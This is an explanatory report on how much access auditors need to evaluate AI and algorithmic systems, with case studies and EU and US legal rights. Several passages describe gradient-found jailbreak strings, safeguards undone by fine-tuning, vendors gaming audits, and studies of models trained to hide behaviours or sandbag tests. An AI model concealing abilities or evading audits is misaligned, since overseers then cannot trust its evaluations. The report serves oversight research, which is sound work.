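Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper method in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The claimant trains as few as seven small models and measures how much accuracy each loses as the gap between groups narrows. The claimant then uses a formula to extrapolate this trade-off to a model as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model has a much wider gap than its accuracy requires, the claimant has shown, without building one, that a fairer alternative exists.

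The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The method covers only one measure of fairness, the difference in selection rates. Cen and colleagues have tried it only on synthetic data, and a court would want to see it work on real hiring records. But it shows that an evaluator can sometimes answer a question about retraining without access to the disputed model.

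### The argument that outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues begin their case against black-box audits with the number of possible inputs. A résumé ranker that uses just 50 yes-or-no features has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a million a second would take 36 years. Evaluators can therefore test only a tiny fraction, and what they find depends on which inputs they think to try. If the ranker rejects everyone who attended one obscure college, they won't find out until they test a résumé that lists it.

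An evaluator with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail by computing the gradient, which shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The gradient covers every part at once, while an evaluator without the weights has to estimate these effects by trial and error. Gradients work best on images. Words can't change by small amounts, but gradients can still help the evaluator choose which ones to swap. These searches often find apparently nonsensical strings that defeat a model's safeguards and that no person would think of typing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were first found by searching open models this way.

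Access to the weights can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an evaluator worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A thousand conversations without pandering don't rule it out. But if a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

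It is also hard to tell from a system's outputs what caused them. A harmless answer may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if an attacker can remove the filter. Asking the system for its reasons doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. And a model that refuses every dangerous request may comply after further training on a small number of harmful examples.

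Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access. Disclosure takes almost no effort, and it would stop a developer from presenting a week of queries as a full inspection.

### The argument for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They reason that the data, the training procedure and the model's untrained structure are each compatible with many finished models, so none of them shows how the ranker in use treats applicants. To find that out, auditors have to examine the trained model, and querying it is the least intrusive way to do so.

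An evaluator who can query a system can test situations that have not arisen yet. A city could run the same test on fifty vendors' rankers and repeat it after each vendor rebuilds its model. Inspecting the internals would take specialists, who would have to adapt their methods to each system.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, because it doesn't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about the default level of access. Cen and Alur would require a specific reason to go beyond queries, because deeper access exposes secrets and slows audits down. Casper and colleagues would give auditors much more access from the start when the stakes are high. Cen and Alur's approach suits a yearly check of hundreds of hiring tools, but works less well for a new frontier model because the evaluator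 may not know in advance which failure to look for.

Black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the developer gives the auditor the same system that it gives everyone else. Cen and Alur's claim that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" is therefore too strong. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how vulnerable black-box fairness audits are when the developer gives the auditor a different system.

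Suppose an auditor submits test applications for 500 men and 500 women, and will pass the ranker if their selection rates differ by no more than five percentage points. The true rates are 30 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women. A vendor that recognises the test can pass by changing 15 women's results from rejected to selected, which raises the women's rate to 25 per cent. The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by mixing the test applications with real ones and submitting them through an ordinary customer's account. A vendor could also hand over the wrong weights, so an auditor who receives a model should run some past applications through it and check that the scores match the recorded ones.

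### How many tests rule out a rare failure

Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with a presumption that stands unless the evidence overturns it. The choice of presumption matters a great deal when failures are rare.

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

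(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor who presumed it was safe can keep that presumption, but the tests come nowhere near disproving a presumption that it fails at least once in a million uses. An employer with 2,000 applicants might reasonably tolerate this uncertainty, since a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would affect fewer than one of them. The developer of a chatbot with a million uses a day should not tolerate it if a failure means helping someone with a weapon.

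The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the evaluator recognises every failure. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a frontier model, so the true upper limit is less certain than it appears in the table.

#### Forecasting from near misses

Three million tests may cost too much, especially if an expert has to read each answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each query was to produce the bad behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

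Output probabilities are very useful for estimating how often a model will produce a rare output. Suppose one query has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a particular forbidden sentence. An evaluator who repeats the query 10,000 times has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the sentence at least once. An evaluator with output probabilities can calculate the 1 in 50,000 chance directly.

These forecasts fail if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that such a gap tends to make the forecast too low, which is more dangerous than too high. An evaluator can test more of the inputs that seem likely to cause failures, but the paper warns that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews recent work, including some newer methods that use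 the model's internal activity to guide the estimate. Those methods need more than black-box access.

### Experiments with more and less access

Recent experiments give mixed support to the idea that evaluators find more when they have more access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid confessing them. An AI agent then used various tools to investigate each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

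| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs. Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the models that were easier to investigate, but gave almost no benefit on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

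This is good evidence that access to a model's internals does not help much without skill in using it, but weaker evidence that the internals contain little of value. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little or could not separate the useful evidence from the noise. A better investigator might do more with the same tools. The most successful tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual conversation format, which a chat window does not allow. An evaluator who negotiates for "black-box access" should ask for this explicitly.

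The results were different for hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team produced five models, two of which concealed an ability during some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. When the second team could study the models' outputs and internal activity but not train them, it classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing. When it could train them, it still classified only two correctly.

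Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. The training sometimes improved models that had hidden nothing, so it was a poor way to identify the ones that had. A release decision depends mainly on what a model can do, so an evaluator can train the model first and then measure its ability, without settling whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to restore in their artificially built models than in a model that came to conceal them on its own.

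#### Matching access to the release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suffice for a minor update or a low-risk model. For a significant jump in ability, evaluators would need grey-box access and details of the developer's test methods and safeguards. Grey-box access in this scheme includes training the model on the evaluator's own data. The third level, white-box access with full internal test reports, is mainly for a step change in ability or a release that depends on the evaluator's result.

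They also treat time as part of access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Many evaluators would learn more from testing a version without safeguards for a month than from having the weights for a week.

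### Whether evaluators need source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument against relying on source code, which is that disclosing it is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated process is fair.

Access to source code may be insufficient because even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour by reading it. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming mistake that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it. A program's behaviour can also depend on things outside the code, such as its settings, the time of day or the version of another program it uses. Publishing a rule also does not prove that an official applied it.

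The US diversity visa lottery illustrates that last problem. If a program draws winners with ordinary random numbers, running it again produces different winners. Even with the complete code, an applicant could not tell whether the announced winners came from an honest draw or from an official who reran the program until a friend won.

An agency may not need to disclose a rule to prove that it followed it. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the rule, before it knows who will apply. It can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that each decision followed the committed rule while keeping the rule secret. This would be useful to tax authorities because publishing a list of the signs of fraud would teach cheats what to avoid.

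These techniques can prove that the same rule was applied to everyone, but they can't show that the rule was a good one. For example, a ranker could apply the penalty on "women's" consistently. Kroll and colleagues discuss further tools against discrimination. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent it, because bias often comes from social processes outside the code. Kim wanted audits of actual effects to remain part of the response.

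Companies have used a simpler version of the argument. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Kroll and colleagues do not support that conclusion. They rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful of the available methods, and prefer tests designed by someone who can see how the system works. They mainly recommend building systems so that others can check them, which is much easier than adding a way to check them afterwards.

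How far the argument holds depends on the kind of system.

#### Hand-written rules

When a system applies a points table that an official wrote for benefits claims, its code contains the rule, and an evaluator who reads the code may need far fewer tests. If the code treats all incomes below $1,200 alike, the evaluator can test one of them and infer the rest, then test on either side of the limit. Without the code, an evaluator might try hundreds of incomes and never learn that the rule changes at $1,200. Evaluators should therefore ask for such a system's source code and settings, and for a log of decisions to show that the agency used that version.

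#### Trained decision systems

Kroll and colleagues are largely right here, because the code shows how the system learned but not what it learned. An evaluator who can have only one kind of access should usually choose to run the trained model on real applications. The next most useful kind is access to the weights if the model is simple, or to the training data if the evaluator wants to find the cause of a gap.

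The code is still useful if the evaluator suspects a mistake in the steps around the model. For example, a program might read "2019–2023" as one year of experience instead of four and lower the applicant's score by 1.2 points. The weights would look reasonable, and queries could reveal the error only if somebody tried that date format.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and rejects the excuse a vendor may give that nobody can explain a learned model. This claim is easier to accept for a ranker with twenty inputs than for a model with billions of weights. But choosing a model that nobody can interpret is a design decision, and the deployer should have to justify it.

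#### Frontier models

Finding out whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon takes skilled testing of a version without safeguards, and preferably some further training of the model. An evaluator could not learn this from the training code or by reading the weights. The code for the product around the model is more informative. It determines which tools the model can use, when a person must approve an action and what the safety filters check. An evaluator of a coding agent should read the permission checks as well as try to get past them, because a check that fails only under unusual conditions may work in every test.

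### Testing without code under M-25-21

Federal agencies often buy AI they cannot inspect. Vought's memo M-25-21 still requires them to test it if it is high-impact, for example by querying the service or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.

Querying is the better method, because the agency controls the test and sees each answer. The fraud detector's buyer could submit past claims whose outcomes it knows, then change one detail at a time to see what moves the score. If the vendor runs the test, it could use a different version of the system or correct embarrassing results by hand. An agency that has to rely on the vendor should:

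- send the claims without the correct answers
- include some claims twice, with only the reference number changed, to see whether the scores agree
- ask for the score of every claim as well as the overall accuracy
- afterwards submit a random sample of the same claims to the live service and compare the scores.

If the agency resubmits 100 claims and 15 get noticeably different scores, the vendor may have tested another version or the system may be unstable. Either is a reason to delay deployment.

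Vought doesn't require agencies to list what their alternative tests could not settle, but agencies should include those gaps among the unknowns in the impact assessment.

Agencies can also get more access than they often settle for. The same memorandum requires them to share custom-developed code, including models and weights, across the federal government, whether they wrote it or bought it. One exception is for code that a contract prevents them from sharing. An agency that commissions a fraud detector should therefore ask for the code and weights before it signs, while it can still negotiate the terms.

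### Choosing the least access that answers the question

An evaluator who asks for full access is more likely to be refused, and a leak would do more harm, but one who asks for too little won't be able to answer the audit's question. The evaluator should first write down that question, then ask whether two systems could look identical at a given level of access even though the answer differs between them. If so, the evaluator needs whatever further access would distinguish them at the least risk to the developer. Otherwise, the current level is enough.

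The rule gives these results:

- **Does the ranker select women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men?** Records of its selections and the applicants' sex are enough, because two rankers that made the same selections have the same impact ratio.
- **Does any word carry a penalty?** Two rankers can agree on every résumé tested and differ on a word nobody tried. The evaluator needs the weights, or a list of inputs short enough to test completely.
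- **Why does "women's" carry a penalty?** The same weights could come from prejudiced hiring decisions or from records that included only a few women, so the evaluator needs the training data and the documents that explain it.
- **Did an agency apply the same written rule to every claimant?** The evaluator needs the rule and the decision logs, or a cryptographic proof that links them.
- **Could a thief bring out a dangerous ability in a frontier model?** Two models can refuse every request in the same way and behave differently after further training, so the evaluator has to be able to train the model.

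A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the evaluator's programs there instead of giving the evaluator a copy. This answers many of the same questions with less risk of theft. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should report that the question remains open. Answering an easier question instead would be misleading, for example by publishing a good impact ratio when the client had asked whether any word lowers the score.

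## Cases in which seeing the code or the model changed the findings

In each of these cases, outsiders first had only a system's outputs or a public description of it, and later saw more. Reading source code exposed the fault in only one, the DNA software that New York City used in criminal cases. In the others, the decisive evidence was a record of the training data, the outcome the system predicted, a copy of the model or a test on an ordinary road.

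### New York City's DNA software

A swab from a gun can pick up DNA from several people. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to calculate how strongly such a mixture points to a suspect, and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017, according to ProPublica. Defence lawyers could see the result for their own client and read the laboratory's published account of its method, but the laboratory kept the program itself secret and for years persuaded judges to refuse requests for the code.

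In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the source code of the New York crime lab's DNA analysis software was relevant evidence, and let the defence examine it under a protective order (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*). The order stopped the defence from sharing what it found. Caproni lifted it the following year at the request of ProPublica, which then posted the code online (ProPublica, *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*).

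The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded some of the data. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* notes that this contradicted the laboratory's description of its method in testimony and in journals.

The tool compares the suspect's DNA with the sample at 15 places in the genome and calculates a likelihood ratio for each:

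likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed DNA ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

It then multiplies the 15 ratios. A result above 1 points towards the suspect, and one below 1 points away. The hidden function left out any place where the DNA variants in the sample made up at least 97 per cent of the variants in any one of four population groups.

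Suppose 14 places give a combined ratio of 8. At the fifteenth, the suspect has a rare variant that is missing from the sample, which makes the ratio there 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 0.8, which slightly favours the suspect. If the function drops the fifteenth place, the laboratory reports 8, which slightly favours the prosecution.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran the published program with the function on and off. The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 mixtures that the laboratory had used to validate the tool. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. By their count, five results changed from correctly excluding someone to wrongly implicating them, and four changed the other way.

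Their detailed results table gives a slightly different split. The tool wrongly implicated someone 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off. In this test, the function therefore changed which comparisons were wrong but not how many. Matthews and colleagues call the number of affected results modest and found no sign that the laboratory had meant to harm defendants. They object more to the secrecy. The laboratory altered the tool in 2011, after a state commission had approved it, and did not tell the commission. An assistant director later said the laboratory had not needed to, because the change did not affect the method.

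Reading the code uncovered the function, but an evaluator with only a working copy of the program could have detected that it had been altered since its approval. They could have rerun some of the validation mixtures and compared the answers with those from the approved version. The alteration affected 104 of the 439 mixtures, so a random sample of 20 would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one affected mixture. Finding out what the alteration did would have required the code or an accurate log of changes.

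### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho sets a yearly limit on what Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, will spend to support each disabled adult who lives at home or in the community. For 2012, it cut the budget of a man known in court papers as K.W. by 29 per cent, to $72,149.30. The notice gave no reason, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*. The organisation, which represents the plaintiffs, writes on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its formula a trade secret.

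The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho froze the cuts and ordered the state to hand over the documents behind its calculations. The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also gave everyone in the programme the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future budget methods.

The formula was a weighted sum, like the simplest applicant ranker. One plaintiff's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. The arithmetic looks correct, but the data used to set the dollar amounts had problems, which the court examined in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

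The state started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record gave a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total. The court puts the loss at 66 per cent, which is consistent with counting from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard. One region was substantially under-represented.

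The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But its own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. In a programme of about 3,600, that is 360 to 540 people, and the state had never checked the actual number. The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process.

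The state already had a warning sign in its files. Before it abolished human review, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with bad budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so the figure does not apply to everyone, but it was ample reason to investigate. Explaining the errors required the records of how the state had built the formula. Source code would have added little, and it would not have helped someone whose assessor had scored them wrongly. That person needed the assessor's score sheets, where a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the sheets but not copy them or use them at a hearing.

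After the disclosure, experts for the two sides still disagreed about how to repair the formula, and the state agreed in a settlement to replace it. In March 2025, the court accepted that officials had made serious efforts but found the state in contempt because it still had no replacement. According to the court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the publisher of the leading candidate refused to share the user's manual with the people who would be assessed, and it stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled for the plaintiffs. An agency that wants to avoid this should settle who may read an assessment tool's manual before it chooses the tool.

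### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, examined one of the most widely used products. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was built to predict medical costs, and by that measure it looked fair, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

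The researchers never asked the manufacturer for its code and had no contact with the company until they had finished. They worked with a large teaching hospital that had the scores, the insurance data used to calculate them and the patients' medical records. They also knew that the algorithm predicted future cost. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

The findings changed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health instead of cost. At the score that put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the people above that score, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if the algorithm had treated equally sick people alike.

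The gap arose because the algorithm predicted cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were. The researchers checked this by training their own models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions.

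Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but this corrected very little. Of those who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The manufacturer, which had not asked for the evaluation, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 per cent.

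Hospitals have the scores, race data and medical records needed to find the disparity. To explain it, they would also need the line in the algorithm's description stating that the system predicts cost. A hospital that had read that line before buying the system could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, then tested this on its own patients.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Output testing initially failed to reveal the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, but later output testing exposed them. In the official test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The profile is public so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, but a manufacturer can also use it to program a car to recognise the test. Volkswagen's software did this, and turned the full emissions controls on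 only during the test.

The nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels on the road as well as in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the results were puzzling enough for regulators to investigate. The researchers had no code from Volkswagen, but they had changed the test conditions to ones the software did not recognise.

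The California Air Resources Board reports in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded an explanation. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

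In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the compiled program that runs in the car's engine controller. They got copies from car enthusiasts and a Volkswagen site for repair shops, along with technical documents that had leaked to enthusiasts' websites. Of 926 versions, 406, spanning eight years, contained a potential cheating function. The function compared time and distance with the profiles of known tests. From late 2014, when California was already investigating, some versions also checked the steering wheel.

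Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had written the function and Volkswagen had enabled it. No emissions measurement could have shown that. Access to a program helps most when the evaluator knows roughly what to look for. The researchers found a different, timer-based device in a Fiat model, which their automatic search would have missed because it looked only for comparisons with test profiles.

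Detecting the excess pollution required only an ordinary car, some measuring equipment and a road, but proving who cheated, and for how long, takes access to the software or a confession.

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud, based on details that included their addresses, mental health history and hobbies. Recipients did not know how the city calculated the score. In an early investigation, the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports and the broadcaster VPRO obtained the source code, the inputs and outputs, and technical documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says these revealed that the city had investigated thousands of high scorers since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds.

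That established the scale of the system. To measure discrimination, the journalists also wanted the trained model so they could test it, and the data used to build it so the tests would be realistic.

The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) describes how journalists got the model file and training data for an algorithm used by the city of Rotterdam. The city handed over the model file after a year of negotiation. It released the training data by accident, inside the code for some charts. In an account for the Pulitzer Center, the journalists write that the code, model and data together let them prove ethnic and gender discrimination and show how it arose. They published their findings in 2023, six years after the city first deployed the model. The city had already stopped using it.

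The city had everyone's scores, so it could have found any gap between groups in an afternoon by comparing their average scores and investigation rates. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test for such a gap. Outsiders without those records needed at least to be able to run the model on realistic cases, which they could not do with the source code alone.

Amsterdam, by contrast, spent years trying to build an unbiased fraud model and tested it for bias before using it on real applications, according to a 2025 analysis by Lighthouse Reports. A live pilot then showed gaps between groups that the earlier tests had not predicted, and the city abandoned the model. Reading the code would not have revealed those gaps in advance, because they depended on who applied and what investigators found. Detecting them required, at a minimum, the pilot's results broken down by group.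 Openness also did not settle the larger argument in the city over whether it should score welfare applicants at all.

### How often evaluators need source code

The DNA case shows that access to source code can matter. For five years, courts relied on a published method that differed from the program in use, and nobody outside the laboratory noticed until an expert read the code. The health-care and Volkswagen cases show that an evaluation without the code can still be useful.

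These cases cannot show how often evaluators need the code, because each became well known after somebody found a fault. Experts who read a program and find nothing rarely publish the result, and nobody has counted the secret functions in programs that no court has opened to inspection. To estimate how much seeing the code helps, researchers would need a list of all the reviews that evaluators carried out, including those that found no fault, with a note of what access each had. Without such a list, they could plant known faults in test systems and give different teams different access, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with language models.

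Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to supply its model. Rotterdam may have been no worse than the other cities. Those that refused avoided the same scrutiny, so when disclosure is voluntary, a city with something to hide has good reason to withhold its model.

The cases also involve fairly small systems, and two of them, the DNA tool and Volkswagen's engine software, ran mostly on rules people had written. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what an evaluator would learn from a frontier model's source code.

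## Legal rights to see source code, and the limits on them

Rotterdam voluntarily gave journalists its fraud model. When a system's owner refuses access, an evaluator needs a legal right to look inside the system, and few evaluators have one.

| Who is asking | What they can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| National authority in the EU checking a high-risk system | Documentation and data sets, with source code as a last resort | It has tried tests and documents first |
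| Notified body in the EU | Data sets and its own tests, with the trained model as a last resort | It has tried every other reasonable means |
| EU AI Office checking a general-purpose model | Source code, weights and up to the access that employees have | The access suits the purpose of the evaluation |
| Someone suing in a US court | Whatever the judge orders | The material is relevant and the request is proportionate |
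| US enforcement agency | Material relevant to its investigation | It has legal grounds to investigate |
| Public agency buying a system | Whatever the contract grants | It negotiated the right before signing |
| Auditor of a frontier developer in Illinois | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | It follows the developer's security rules |

Researchers, journalists and rejected applicants have no right to the code under any of these rules unless they go to court.

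### Regulators in the European Union

EU countries have market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and now also AI systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the developer of a high-risk system must give them full access to its documentation and to the data it used for training and testing, as far as their task requires. They can see the source code only after a reasoned request that meets both of these conditions:

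- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- Tests, audits and checks based on the developer's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Suppose the applicant ranker misreads "2019–2023" as one year of experience instead of four. An authority finds that some applicants score 1.2 points lower than others with the same history, and nothing in the documentation explains the difference. The authority can then show that tests and documents were not enough to find the cause and that the code would probably reveal it. It should keep a record of every test, because a developer could contest a request for code if the authority had skipped the earlier steps. Since the high-risk requirements don't apply to listed uses until December 2027, authorities will have little reason to request code this way before then.

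An authority would need the model weights to see the ranker's penalty on the word "women's", but Article 74 does not mention them. The authority could try to get them under the EU's general product-safety rules. *High-risk AI transparency* (Söderlund, 2025) describes the powers in those rules as very broad. Authorities can demand technical information about a product, inspect premises without warning, and acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority that posed as an employer could submit paired résumés without the developer recognising the test.

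Notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale, have different rights under the version of the European Commission's *Annex VII* that legislators adopted in 2024. They can examine the data sets, demand further tests, and visit the sites where the developer designs and tests the system. If the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. Once all other reasonable means have failed, they can ask for the trained model and its relevant parameters, which would include the weights, but Annex VII does not mention source code.

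Developers assess most listed uses themselves, however, so no notified body will ask for the weights of most rankers.

#### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the widest rights. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It does not have to exhaust the documents before investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API) or other technical means, "including source code". It must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

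Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include source code, weights, the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. If the evaluation requires it, the Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. This should cover further training and versions without safeguards, although the regulation names neither. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the rules came into force on 10 August 2026.

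The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without these logs, the developer cannot learn the test questions or adjust the model to them. But logs also help catch intruders and dishonest evaluators, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own.

#### People affected by a decision

An applicant rejected by the ranker in Germany cannot use Article 74 or Article 92. But EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how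 much the person can see.

### Courts, agencies and contracts in the United States

No general US law entitles outsiders to an AI system's source code, so they usually seek it through a lawsuit. In federal civil cases, each side can demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and trade secrets are not absolutely protected. The judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees them, as Judge Caproni did for New York's DNA software. The Blueprint recommended such access for systems in sensitive domains, but it was not binding, so claimants depend on the ordinary discovery rules.

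Those rules create two difficulties for a rejected applicant. First, discovery generally starts only after the applicant has filed a complaint with enough facts to make discrimination plausible, so the applicant needs some evidence, which paired résumés could supply, before examining the ranker. Second, if the applicant sues only the employer, the applicant must subpoena the developer as a non-party, and the court can refuse to enforce a subpoena for trade secrets unless the applicant shows a substantial need for them. A good request names the weights, training data and version history as well as the code, and explains what the applicant could learn from each.

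Criminal courts have disagreed about access even to the same program. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to give a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, which analyses mixtures of DNA. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the program's maker to let defence experts examine the code under a protective order.

#### Subpoenas by enforcement agencies

The EEOC can subpoena evidence relevant to a discrimination charge without suing first. In *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010), a woman with hearing and speech impairments had complained after the supermarket chain Kroger rejected her job application. The agency subpoenaed Kronos, which made the personality test Kroger used. A federal appeals court let the agency seek information about how the test affected people with disabilities, including for jobs and stores she had not applied to. But the court did not let it use a complaint about disability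 to obtain material about race.

A subpoena is a poor substitute for routine testing because applicants rarely complain about a ranker they have never heard of, and when they do, the complaint limits what the agency can see. A commissioner can file a charge without an outside complaint, but still needs some reason to suspect discrimination.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. For example, it could ask for the test records of a developer that had advertised a ranking system as free of bias.

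#### Contracts

A public agency can negotiate for access to source code before it buys a system. Otherwise it generally gets the vendor's standard licence, which rarely includes the code. The contract should let the agency's staff, outside evaluator and inspector general see the code. It should also cover every new version, or the vendor could show one version and later install another. The vendor may charge more for these terms or decline to bid, so small agencies would do better to negotiate together.

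#### The Illinois auditor

The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditors of large frontier developers access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. Which materials are necessary depends on the audit's purpose, which is to check compliance. If the developer's framework requires a virology test before each release, the auditor needs the original results and a record of the model version to confirm that staff ran the test, but probably not the weights.

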